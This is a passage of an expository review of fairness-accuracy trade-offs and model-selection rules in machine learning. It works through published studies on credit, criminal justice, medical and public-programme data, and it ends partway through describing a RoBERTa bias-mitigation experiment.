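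In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, law professor Cofone (2025) finds claims of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in a Google policy paper, a call for research from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and many academic works. He argues that "accuracy" in these claims means agreement with whatever outcome the developers could record. Courts' tools, for example, predict arrests, which are a biased measure of crime, so a fairness adjustment that makes a tool less accurate about arrests could make it more accurate about crime.

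Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist under three conditions. The fairness measure must not be about accuracy, the recorded outcome must closely match what the decision-maker cares about, and the record must not be biased.

The last two conditions are sound, and they refute the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy in the sense that matters. The inequality still holds for any fixed measure, including a perfect one. The conditions also don't show that a particular adjustment helps. If the bank's records had been biased in favour of group B instead, the same change of cut-offs would have reduced accuracy more than it seemed to. Cofone concedes in a footnote that an adjustment can correct too little or too much. Getting it right requires estimating the bias, and the estimates he cites for arrests vary widely. Some criminologists find Black suspects more than twice as likely to be arrested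 as white suspects, while others put the gap in the probability of arrest at between 9% and 22%.

The condition about fairness measures is weaker. A measure that consists entirely of error rates can still conflict with accuracy. Cofone reasons that equalised odds can't, because it consists of error rates. In the loan example, though, the bank identifies 93% of the good borrowers in group A and 78% of those in group B with the original cut-off of 50%. Equalised odds requires these true positive rates to be equal, so the bank has to move the cut-off for at least one group, and every such move lowers accuracy.

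### When the current model isn't the best one

A model may overfit, which means it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold for new people. A fairness penalty can reduce overfitting because the model is no longer trained only to match the training answers. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, tested whether developers could take advantage of this effect by choosing training settings more carefully.

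Islam and colleagues first trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings, such as size and learning speed, and kept the most accurate one. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods. One method penalises differences in predictions between subgroups, such as Black women and white men. The other adds a second network that predicts a person's group from the first network's predictions, and penalises the first network when the second is right. From each batch of 960, they picked the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the ordinary one on a separate set of records. The table shows the second method's results on people left out of both training and selection, with the gap in demographic parity for one attribute per dataset.

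| Dataset (attribute) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fairer | Gap, ordinary | Gap, fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 68.8% | 69.4% | 14.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Adult (sex) | 85.4% | 85.6% | 18.4 points | 14.9 points |
| Bank marketing (age) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Heritage Health (age) | 86.0% | 86.4% | 39.7 points | 38.9 points |

The gains in accuracy are too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. On COMPAS, the 0.6-point gain amounts to about nine people. The fairer networks also came from ten times as many attempts. It is safer to conclude that fairness improved with no visible loss of accuracy, though the improvement was large only on COMPAS. The ordinary networks also overfitted most on COMPAS, which fits the explanation.

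Larger improvements in fairness elsewhere came with lower accuracy. Islam and colleagues tried a smaller search that kept the ordinary network's settings and varied only the strength of the fairness method, with a looser requirement on accuracy. On Heritage Health, this narrowed the age gap to 30.8 points and lowered accuracy to 85.5%. On Adult, it narrowed the gap between men and women to 12.0 points and lowered accuracy to 85.2%. Under the original requirement, the smaller search had found no way to improve fairness without losing accuracy on Adult or the bank data. On COMPAS, one of its networks had a slightly wider gap between men and women than the ordinary one.

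### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Even the best model usually has close rivals. The set of near-equally accurate models contains everything within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{loss}(f) \le \text{loss}(f^*) + \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the type of model under consideration, $f^*$ is the best model of that type, and the loss is a measure of error. Researchers also call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

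These models can differ a great deal. If two models give different yes-or-no answers about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can therefore disagree about as many as 20%. With that much disagreement, the gaps between groups can be quite different in each model, and the same person can get a different decision depending on which model is used.

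*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) introduces FaiRS, a method for searching this set. FaiRS fixes an acceptable loss, usually a little above that of the model already in use, and looks for the model with the smallest gap, whereas most fairness methods fix an acceptable gap and look for the most accurate model. FaiRS suits a bank that knows what default rate it can tolerate but not what difference in credit scores would be acceptable.

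The search puts a price $\lambda$ on exceeding the permitted loss, and looks for the model that minimises

$$\text{disparity}(f) + \lambda\,\big(\text{loss}(f) - \text{permitted loss}\big).$$

If that model's loss is above the limit, the algorithm raises the penalty on loss and trains another model on reweighted data. If the loss is below the limit, it lowers the penalty. After many rounds, the result is a random mixture of models, which Coston and colleagues reduce to a mixture of at most two. Maximising the disparity in the same way gives the other end of the range.

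They used FaiRS to audit COMPAS on ProPublica's data. They compared COMPAS with simple models that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and whose loss on the training data was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black defendants than for white defendants.

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap in the set | Largest gap in the set | COMPAS |
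|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a wider gap than any of these models, so its accuracy does little to justify the size of its gap. The results also partly support the case for a trade-off. The overall gap could be eliminated or even reversed, but among people who didn't reoffend, every model in the set rated Black defendants as riskier on average. Removing this second gap would require a larger loss of accuracy or a different type of model. The data leave out people who stayed in jail, and "reoffending" here means a new charge, so Cofone's objection applies to this audit too.

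Coston and colleagues ran the credit test on 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. They trained a model on the funded loans, used it to estimate the missing outcomes for the other applications, and ran FaiRS on the completed data. The gap in predicted risk between the two groups shrank, and the models ranked applicants about as well as before. When they checked only the funded loans, all the models looked fairer than they were.

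However, the credit test favoured the method. Only 2% of the funded loans had defaulted and the other outcomes were unknown, so the researchers simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults. The simulated funding decisions depended only on facts in the data, as the method assumes, whereas a real loan officer may also have acted on something that nobody wrote down.

### Deliberate choice and lucky picks

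If the set contains fair models, a team might hope to land on one by accident. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, tested this hope by considering every possible way of giving $N$ people a yes or a no. A set of answers counts as accurate enough if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i\,|2p_i - 1| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1 if the answer about person $i$ differs from the best one, and 0 otherwise. This is the cost from the loan example, where 20 changes at 0.2 each came to 2% of 200 people. To find the fairest set of answers by demographic parity, it is enough to sort each group by cost and change the cheapest helpful answers first. A computer can do this quickly even for large datasets.

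On German Credit and Heritage Health, giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy removed the gap in selection rates. On Adult, it took slightly more than two points. Models picked at random from the same set were much less fair. Random picking did best on German Credit, where choosing the fairest of 40 random picks, while allowing a two-point loss of accuracy, would cut the gap by about 46%.

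Picking a model at random also wastes accuracy. Dai and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, the average model in the set loses almost as much accuracy as the set allows. This is because there are vastly more ways to make many changes than few. Most of these changes do nothing for fairness, so a team that picks at random loses accuracy for little gain in fairness.

But the comparison exaggerates the benefit a company could expect. The set includes patterns of answers that no ordinary training would produce, and the deliberate search changes the answers people get based on their group, which may be illegal. The comparison's accuracy figures also rely on estimated probabilities. Random picks from a more realistic set of only logistic regression models did better on Heritage Health than picks from all possible answers. Laufer and colleagues, cited by Dai and colleagues, proved that finding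 the fairest model is computationally hard in general and warned that a model may not stay as fair on new data.

### Finding the extremes without listing every model

A team restricted to one type of model may want to know whether a fair version exists. The set of sufficiently accurate models can be far too large to list, so *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) treats the search as an optimisation problem. For a points-based scorecard, a standard solver chooses the points for each feature, subject to limits on the number of errors and the number of features. It finds the scorecards with the smallest and largest fairness gaps, and proves that no scorecard within those limits has a gap outside that range. The method counts errors directly, whereas FaiRS used a smooth substitute for the count.

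In one test, scorecards predicted credit card defaults in Taiwan. With up to 15 features and the strictest limit on errors, the gap ranged from 16 points against women to 6 points against men. With at most nine features and a looser limit, it ranged from 12.4 points to 0.9 points, both against women. The looser limit let a scorecard's error exceed the best scorecard's by up to a tenth of the difference between the best scorecard's error and the error from always guessing the more common answer. Langlade and colleagues conclude that disadvantaging women is "certifiably inevitable" for such short scorecards.

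The proof applies to fewer cases than this suggests. The figures are averages over five samples of 500 people, and the 0.9-point average has a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so in at least one sample some scorecard must have predicted more defaults for men. Langlade and colleagues also tried decision diagrams, which are flow charts whose branches can rejoin. Even under the strictest limit, the gap in these ranged from about 28 points against women to 19 against men. So a gap that is unavoidable in one simple type of model may be avoidable in another. These gaps were measured on the same 500 people used to build each model, so the ranges may be narrower for new people.

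### Four public programmes

In *Machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how making models fairer affected their accuracy on practical problems, three of which came from work with government agencies. Each programme had a fixed number of places to fill.

- A Kansas county could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail.
- Housing inspectors in San Jose, California, had 4,500 properties to check and too few staff to visit them all every year.
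- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- DonorsChoose, an American crowdfunding site for schools, had published data that the researchers used to imagine a scheme for helping 1,000 struggling projects.

They measured accuracy by the precision of the list, and fairness by comparing the groups' true positive rates. To equalise these rates, they gave each group its own cut-off, keeping the list the same length.

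In the first Kansas experiment, the remedy lowered precision by an average of 0.0006, less than one person on a list of 500. In later tests there, the selected models had found at-risk white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than at-risk Black people, and the remedy brought the rates close to equal. Precision barely changed in the other three programmes either, although one of the original gaps was as large as 250%. Choosing a fairer model from the ordinary candidates would not have been enough in Kansas, because all of them had significant gaps.

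Accuracy probably fell so little partly because the lists were short. If 30 people just above the cut-off have a 55% chance of the outcome, and the 30 who replace them have a 53% chance, the list loses less than one correct choice on average. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that each group had enough additional people close to the cut-off who had the outcome, and they warn that programmes with more places may need larger adjustments. Very small groups were a problem. When the researchers picked a separate best model for each ethnic group, they overestimated how well the model for Hispanic people would work, and the list ended up with too few Hispanic people.

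These results suggest that fairness is unlikely to require a large loss of accuracy in programmes of this kind. The loss on the Adult dataset, about two points, is harder to dismiss and would matter to a lender with thin margins.

### Equality by making people worse off

Overall accuracy also may not show which groups are worse off after a model is made fairer. For example, a screening system might catch 80 of every 100 cancers in white patients and 70 of every 100 in Black patients. A new version that catches 65 in each group closes the gap, but it misses 15 more of every 100 cancers in white patients and five more of every 100 in Black patients.

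Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it is common. They cite a 2022 study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates between groups by lowering the average rate for every group. They also compare levelling down with the decision by Jackson, Mississippi, to close all its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court let the closures stand in 1971.

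Usually one group gains and another loses, and the loan example shows why. These are some of the bank's options:

| Policy | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 60 | 40 | 86% |
| Meet in the middle | 50 | 50 | 84% |
| Lower group B's cut-off to 30% | 60 | 50 | 85% |
| Lower group B's cut-off to 20% | 60 | 60 | 82% |

A method that requires equal rates and then maximises accuracy will raise group B's rate and lower group A's until they match. But group B gets the same 50 loans under the third policy, which is more accurate and takes no loans away from group A. The ten people in A who lose their loans do so only to make the rates equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult data. Fairlearn raised the selection rate for women and lowered it for men.

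They propose setting a minimum for each group instead:

$$\text{maximise accuracy}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_a(f) \ge m \ \text{ for every group } a,$$

where $M_a$ is a rate that benefits people, such as the share of cancers found. Making one group worse off never helps to meet a minimum, so the model has no reason to do it unless another group needs the room. In the loan example, a minimum selection rate of 50% leads to the third policy and a minimum of 60% to the fourth.

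Reaching full equality this way usually lowers accuracy more, as the drop to 82% illustrates. On Adult, where more than three quarters of people have the negative outcome, accuracy fell steeply as Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the minimum selection rate towards 100%. A lower minimum reduces accuracy less but can leave a gap, and someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

The minimum must also apply to something that helps people. The fourth policy lends to ten people in group B who have only a 20% chance of repaying, so we can expect eight of them to default. A minimum true positive rate would suit this bank better, because the bank would meet it by finding good borrowers.

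The objection to levelling down is strongest when one person can gain without another losing, as with an accurate diagnosis. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unjustified advantage can be fair when resources are scarce. The Kansas county had only 500 outreach places, so it could not include more Black people without leaving someone else out.

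## How can accuracy and fairness be combined to choose a model?

When greater fairness means lower accuracy, a team with several candidate models has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much fairness. It needs a fairness score for each model and a rule for weighing that score against accuracy. Software often supplies defaults for both, but different defaults can lead the team to choose different models, and each default reflects a judgement about whose errors matter.

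### Turning group scores into one number

Han and colleagues point out that anyone calculating a fairness number must choose what to compare and how to average it. The comparison can use the groups' scores themselves, the gap between each score and the average, or the ratio of each score to the average. Gaps and ratios often rank models differently. Suppose one hiring model selects 4% of men and 2% of women, and another selects 60% of men and 50% of women. The first model has the smaller gap, at 2 percentage points compared with 10. The second is fairer by ratio, because women are 83% as likely as men to be selected, compared with 50% under the first.

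The averaging matters as well. These two invented models were tested on four groups, and both have an average true positive rate of 80%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean gap | Root mean square gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 85% | 75% | 75% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Model Y | 83% | 83% | 83% | 71% | 4.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |

Model Y is fairer by the mean gap, and Model X by the other two measures. The root mean square squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. All three are versions of the generalised mean,

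$$\mathcal{M}_p(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

with $p=1$ for the mean, $p=2$ for the root mean square and $p=\infty$ for the largest value. When the values are gaps, a higher $p$ gives more weight to the groups furthest from the average. The choice of $p$ is therefore a choice between many people treated slightly unequally and a few treated very unequally.

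A model with more than two possible answers needs another round of averaging, across those answers. Han and colleagues compared two snapshots, from a single training run, of a network that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. For DJs, the later snapshot was reasonably fair between people from richer and poorer countries but not between men and women. The earlier one had gaps on both counts but found more of the DJs. For paralegals, the earlier snapshot was fairer on both counts but much less accurate. Judging which snapshot is fairer overall requires deciding how to combine the results for all 28 occupations.

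They advise researchers who care most about the worst-served group to use the lowest group score, and those who care about inequality between groups to use gaps or ratios. They also suggest publishing the full confusion matrices. For the occupation model, these contain about 3,000 numbers, from which readers can calculate most of the measures they prefer.

### Three models and six rules

In this invented example, a team has three candidate models. It scores each model's fairness as 1 minus the gap in accuracy between two groups of equal size.

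| | Accuracy | Fairness | Accuracy, better-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.775 |

These are the usual rules for choosing between them, with typical settings:

| Rule | Method | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off curve | Drop every model that another one matches or beats on both scores, and beats on at least one | A, B and C all remain |
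| Limit on accuracy loss | Maximise fairness, with accuracy at least $0.90 - \delta$; here $\delta = 0.01$ | A |
| Fairness floor | Maximise accuracy, with fairness at least $\tau$; here $\tau = 0.95$ | C |
| Weighted sum | Maximise $\alpha \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{fairness}$; here $\alpha = 0.5$ | B |
| Distance to the ideal point | Minimise $\sqrt{(0.90 - \text{accuracy})^2 + (0.95 - \text{fairness})^2}$ | B |
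| Best worst-off group | Maximise the lowest group accuracy | B |

The trade-off curve requires the weakest assumption, that more accuracy and more fairness are both good. It reduces the number of candidate models, but rarely to one.

A team that sets a limit on accuracy loss puts accuracy first and improves fairness only as far as the limit allows. Model B gains 10 points of fairness and loses 3 of accuracy, but a limit of one point rules it out even if that is a good trade-off. With a limit of 3 points the team would choose B, and with 10 it would choose C.

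A fairness floor instead puts fairness first, so no gain in accuracy can make up for falling below it. If the floor is 0.95, a model that scores 0.949 fails and one that scores 0.951 passes, even though both scores are only estimates from limited test data. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests a softer version, which penalises a shortfall from the required level more heavily than a surplus.

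A weighted sum requires deciding how many points of fairness a point of accuracy is worth. At $\alpha = 0.5$, they are worth the same. Model A has the highest sum only if a point of accuracy is worth more than 3.3 points of fairness, which means $\alpha$ above 0.77. Model C is 7 points less accurate than B and 5 points fairer, so it has the highest sum only if $\alpha$ is below 0.42. Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. If Model B had scored 0.84 and 0.86, it would still be on the trade-off curve, but no weight would select it, because it would lie below the straight line between A and C.

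In practice, the scale of each measure acts as a weight in the distance rule, so the rule is less neutral than it looks, even though nobody has to set a weight. The ideal point combines the best accuracy and the best fairness that any candidate achieves, here 0.90 and 0.95. The distances from it are 0.15 for A, 0.058 for B and 0.10 for C, so B is the closest. Han and colleagues advise putting both measures on a common scale first. One way is to divide each by the range of values observed, and B still wins after that. But suppose the team adds a useless model that gives everyone the same answer, with an accuracy of 0.50 and a fairness score of 1.00. The rescaled distances become 1.00 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.35 for C, so adding the useless model changes the team's choice from B to C.

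Choosing the model that works best for the worst-off group takes inequality into account only where it affects that group. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, uses a version of this rule. It first removes every model that another one beats across the groups, then chooses the remaining model that works best for the disadvantaged group.

That first step would have eliminated Model C, because B is more accurate for both groups. Using the fairness floor therefore meant choosing a model that serves everyone worse than B does, which is levelling down. C stayed on the ordinary trade-off curve only because that method treats a small gap as good in itself.

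*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a check for this. It uses the distance rule to pick an ordinary model as a baseline, then sorts the other models by how each group fares against it. If A were the baseline, B would count as a compromise, since one group gains and the other loses, and C would count as harming both. When a method produces only models that harm both groups, the benchmark picks the one closest to the baseline and ignores the accuracy gap between groups, because a model can close that gap by guessing at random.

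Looking at the group scores before applying a floor takes no extra work and would have been enough to reject C. *Addressing Fairness Issues in Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis* (2022) describes the distance and worst-off rules as common choices in its field and advises practitioners to choose based on the application's needs.

### Why researchers' comparisons disagree

The choice of rule also affects research on methods for making models fairer. Most of these methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so each produces many models, and researchers usually report only one. Han and colleagues found that earlier studies had chosen theirs by lowest training loss, highest accuracy, visual inspection, a limit on one of the two scores, or distance to the ideal point. If one study reports its most accurate model and another its most balanced one, their results may differ because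 of the rule rather than the method.

They tested this with four methods on the occupation data, nearly 400,000 biographies from the web. INLP repeatedly removes from a text's vector the information that reveals the writer's group. The other three, ADV, DADV and A-ADV, train the model against a second network that tries to guess the group. For each method, Han and colleagues used seven rules to select models on one part of the data, then measured each selected model's distance from perfect accuracy and fairness on another part. The table shows five of the rules. Lower numbers are better in every column except the last.

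| Method | Smallest distance | Highest accuracy | Highest accuracy, with fairness up 5 points | Highest fairness | Highest fairness, within 10 points of accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 41.9 | **41.9** | 52.6 | 70.2 | 41.9 | 39.8 |
| ADV | 39.0 | 44.6 | 43.3 | 49.4 | **41.2** | 43.6 |
| DADV | 37.9 | 44.7 | 41.0 | **39.9** | 41.9 | **44.5** |
| A-ADV | **36.9** | 45.4 | **39.5** | 62.1 | 42.8 | 44.0 |

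Each of the four methods wins under at least one selection rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule. When models were selected purely on fairness, the chosen INLP model had a perfect fairness score but an accuracy of only 29.8%. About 30% of the training biographies belong to professors, so the model was probably predicting "professor" for nearly every biography.

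Han and colleagues propose comparing whole trade-off curves by the area underneath them. In its simplest form this is

$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 \text{Acc}(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $\text{Acc}(\tau)$ is the accuracy of the best model whose fairness is at least $\tau$, or zero if there is none. For a method that could produce only models A, B and C, the area would be $0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.87 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.847$. No one has to pick a point on the curve, so no selection rule can tilt the comparison. On the occupation data, DADV came out slightly ahead of A-ADV, although A-ADV had won under more of the seven rules. (The lead is small, and the accuracy and fairness of the selected models varied by several points between training runs.)

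The area has its own weakness, because it also increases with good performance in regions nobody would use, such as very fair models with very low accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore also offer a partial area, limited to models above some minimum accuracy or fairness. Setting that minimum again requires a value judgement, but at least the researcher has to state it. A hospital or bank still has to choose one model, and it can't do that by comparing areas.

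### Automated search

Developers typically try hundreds of combinations of hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the type of model and its size. Software usually runs this search and keeps the most accurate model. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) added fairness to the search.

Fairband adapts an existing method called Hyperband. It ranks candidate models by a weighted sum of performance and fairness. In the first round, it trains 81 models, each with different settings, on about 1% of the data, then keeps the best third and trains those on three times as much data. After four such cuts, one model remains, trained on all the data. Later rounds start with fewer candidates and more data. Fairband assumes that candidates that do well on a little data will also do well on a lot.

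It can also set the weight on performance automatically:

$$\alpha = 0.5 + 0.5\,(\text{average fairness} - \text{average performance}).$$

If the candidates average 0.30 on fairness and 0.60 on performance, then $\alpha$ is 0.35, and the search leans towards fairer models.

The main test used over 500,000 real bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. A false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank turns away. Cruz and colleagues measured performance by the share of fraud caught, aiming to keep the false positive rate below 5%. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest. The results are averages over 15 runs.

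| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband (performance only) | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Fairband, equal weights | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Fairband, automatic weight | 64.0% | 74.2% |

Cruz and colleagues report that the automatic version improved fairness by 111% and reduced performance by 6%, both in relative terms. In absolute terms, about four more of every 100 fraudsters got an account. With Hyperband, honest applicants in the worst-treated age group were about 2.8 times as likely to be rejected as those in the best-treated group. With Fairband, they were about 1.3 times as likely. The bank would approve about 411 more honest older applicants a month.

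The automatic weight behind this seemingly good trade comes from the candidates' average scores and doesn't reflect the cost of fraud or a wrongful rejection. With equal weights, which seem just as reasonable, the chosen model would have let through 16 more of every 100 fraudsters. Cruz and colleagues mention a better way to set the weight, which is for the organisation to decide how much it would pay to prevent one false positive in the disadvantaged group.

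### Searching over several kinds of fairness

Optimising a model for one kind of fairness can make another kind worse. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, therefore searched for settings that scored well on F1 and four fairness measures at once: demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity and a simple measure of individual fairness, based on whether people with the same true outcome get the same decision. Their tool, ManyFairHPO, imitates evolution by keeping the settings that no others beat on every measure, then combining and mutating them to produce the next generation.

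On five standard data sets, the trade-off curves from the joint search were about as good as those from separate searches for each measure. The results also show which measures conflict. Robertson and colleagues define the conflict that measure $i$ creates for measure $j$ as

$$C(i,j) = H_j(\text{search for } j) - H_j(\text{search for } i),$$

where $H_j$ is a score for how good a trade-off a search found between F1 and measure $j$. A large value means that pursuing $i$ does little for $j$. The conflicts differed greatly between data sets, so a team can't look them up in advance.

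One example of the tool's use combines data on law school applicants from the 1990s with an invented negotiation. A university cares about academic standards and its diversity committee about equal acceptance rates, so they agree to give F1 and demographic parity a weight of 0.5 each. They then compare two models with similar overall error. The model chosen for demographic parity has a gap of 18 percentage points between the acceptance rates of Black and white applicants, compared with 23 points for the model chosen for individual fairness. Its acceptance rate for Black applicants is 5 points higher, with qualified applicants accounting for 3 of those points and unqualified applicants for 2. The negotiators worry that unqualified students will struggle and so reinforce prejudice against Black applicants. They keep the weight of F1 at 0.5, but reduce demographic parity to 0.2 and give individual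 fairness 0.3.

The negotiators' decision is hard to justify with these figures. The individually fair model, which the new weights favour, turns away more qualified Black applicants than unqualified ones. The feared increase in prejudice is also an assumption, since the study did not follow any students. Still, seeing two models' decisions side by side let the negotiators argue about real consequences, which they could not have done with a single score.

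A model search can also include methods designed to reduce bias, and these may interact. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested combinations of them on a clinical prediction task. Some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made results worse. A team has to test the combination it plans to use, because good results for each method alone don't guarantee good results together.

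### Which model would people choose?

If every rule contains a value judgement, one could ask the public to make that judgement. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people which of three imaginary skin-cancer models would be morally most desirable to use in hospitals.

| | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
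| Model 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Model 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Most people chose Model 1, the most accurate and least equal. Others, who saw the same three options for a model that predicted how severe a patient's flu would be, gave accuracy less weight. Similarly, people gave accuracy more weight for a model that affected prison sentences than for one that affected bail. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people care more about accuracy when the stakes are high.

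The survey is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Model 3 is worse than Model 1 for both women and men, so people can reject it without putting accuracy before fairness. Only the choice between Models 1 and 2 tests whether they put accuracy first. Compared with Model 1, Model 2 is right for one more woman in 100 and seven fewer men in 100, and someone who didn't know their own sex might reasonably prefer Model 1. The rule that favours the worst-off group would select Model 2.

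Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, object that the respondents lacked the information they needed most, which was how many cancers each model would miss. They ask readers to imagine that the table is about breast cancer, which is much rarer in men. If the extra point of accuracy for women meant fewer missed cancers overall, Model 2 could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. (They also describe the respondents as picking the "fairest" model. The question was which one was more desirable, and a person can find Model 1 unfair and still want hospitals to use it.)

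In the main part of the same study, people saw pairs of equally accurate algorithms and said which was more discriminatory. Demographic parity best fitted the answers of 80% of participants in a crime scenario and 73% in a cancer scenario. This may partly reflect the task, because each test showed only ten imaginary people, and unequal selection is easier to spot than unequal error rates. When a menu displayed all the measures, only 9 of 20 people in the cancer scenario followed demographic parity.

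The participants were online workers in the United States, younger and more liberal than the general population, and none of them would be affected by the models. Patients might answer differently, and so might women, on whom Model 1 makes most of its errors. A majority vote would not settle which model to choose, because if one group is much larger than the other, its members could vote for the model that works best for them.

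### Newer tools for choosing

Some recent tools make the options easier to see but leave the judgement to people. In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025) describe each model by how much it relies on each input feature. They then learn a distance measure that puts models with similar accuracy and fairness close together, and use a standard clustering method to sort large numbers of models into a few groups.

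They applied this to 200 decision trees trained on the Adult census data. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing scores 0.5. They measured fairness as a form of demographic parity for the worst-treated group by race, sex or age, where the best score is 1.

| Number of models | Average performance | Average fairness |
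|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.549 | 0.962 |
| 36 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| 36 | 0.889 | 0.461 |
| 15 | 0.894 | 0.338 |
| 54 | 0.896 | 0.195 |

Moving from the last group to the third lowers performance by less than one point and more than doubles the fairness score. Few people would reject that trade, however they weighed performance against fairness. The fairest models ignore almost every feature and give nearly everyone the same prediction, while the most accurate ones use sex and age directly.

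However, Kitharidis and colleagues built the distance measure from the accuracy and fairness scores, so we should expect the groups to line up along the trade-off curve, as they do. Sorting the models by those two scores alone might have worked about as well. They have not yet tested whether the tool helps anyone make a better choice.

In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) choose between models while the models are already making decisions. They score each one by

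$$U = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{gap} - \text{cost},$$

where the cost is the price of using the model. If the three models in the earlier example cost the same, A would win with $\lambda$ below 0.3, C with $\lambda$ above 1.4, and B in between.

These scores are unknown at the start, so the algorithm uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each model, it keeps a range of plausible values for the accuracy and for each group's selection rate. When a new case arrives, it draws one value at random from each range, calculates $U$ for each model, and gives the case to the model with the highest result. As it collects more data on a model, it narrows that model's ranges. A model with little data sometimes gets a high $U$ and is tried, while a model with a poor record rarely is.

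Kher and colleagues tested it on seven data sets, with candidates that included ordinary classifiers, 56 large language models and panels of human raters. After 50,000 cases of judging whether online comments were toxic, using the language models in turn had been an average of 16.7 points less accurate than always using the best one. Thompson sampling had been 1.9 points less accurate. It was the best of six methods in 12 of 14 comparisons that counted only accuracy or only fairness. Its advantage was less reliable with 10,000 cases or fewer, or when outcomes took a long time to arrive.

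Small groups slow learning because the algorithm seldom receives data on their members. In the guarantee that Kher and colleagues prove, one part of the possible loss grows with $\lambda/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the population. When that share is 3.6%, as in one of their data sets, this part is 3.7 times as large as it is for two groups of equal size.

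The method also assumes that the true outcome of every case eventually becomes known. This holds for comments that someone later checks, but not for loan applications that a bank rejects. While the algorithm is still learning, some people get decisions from models that it later stops using. This matters little for sorting insurance claims, but a hospital would need a good reason to experiment on its patients this way.

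## What changes when behaviour also counts in the choice?

A team that has scored models for accuracy and fairness may also know how much they rely on gendered words, or how closely their reasons match a person's. Counting this behaviour can change which model the team should pick. Brandl and colleagues found an example in 2023, when they measured performance, fairness and several kinds of behaviour in the same language models.

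### Biographies and court cases

In one task, a model read a short biography and chose one of five medical occupations. In the 8,000 training biographies, women made up 91% of the nurses and men 85% of the surgeons. In the other task, a model read the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted which of five articles of the human rights convention the state had violated. The groups were cases against Eastern European states, which made up about 80% of the training set, and cases against all other states.

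Every model was a version of RoBERTa, from 2019. The baseline had ordinary training, and five others used methods meant to make a model fairer:

- Group parity repeats examples from the rarer group in each occupation, such as male nurses, until both groups are equally common.
- Gender neutralisation replaces names, titles and pronouns with neutral ones. (It has no simple equivalent for countries, so the researchers left it out of the court task.)
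- Group robust optimisation also balances the groups, and gives more weight during training to the group for which the model is doing worse.
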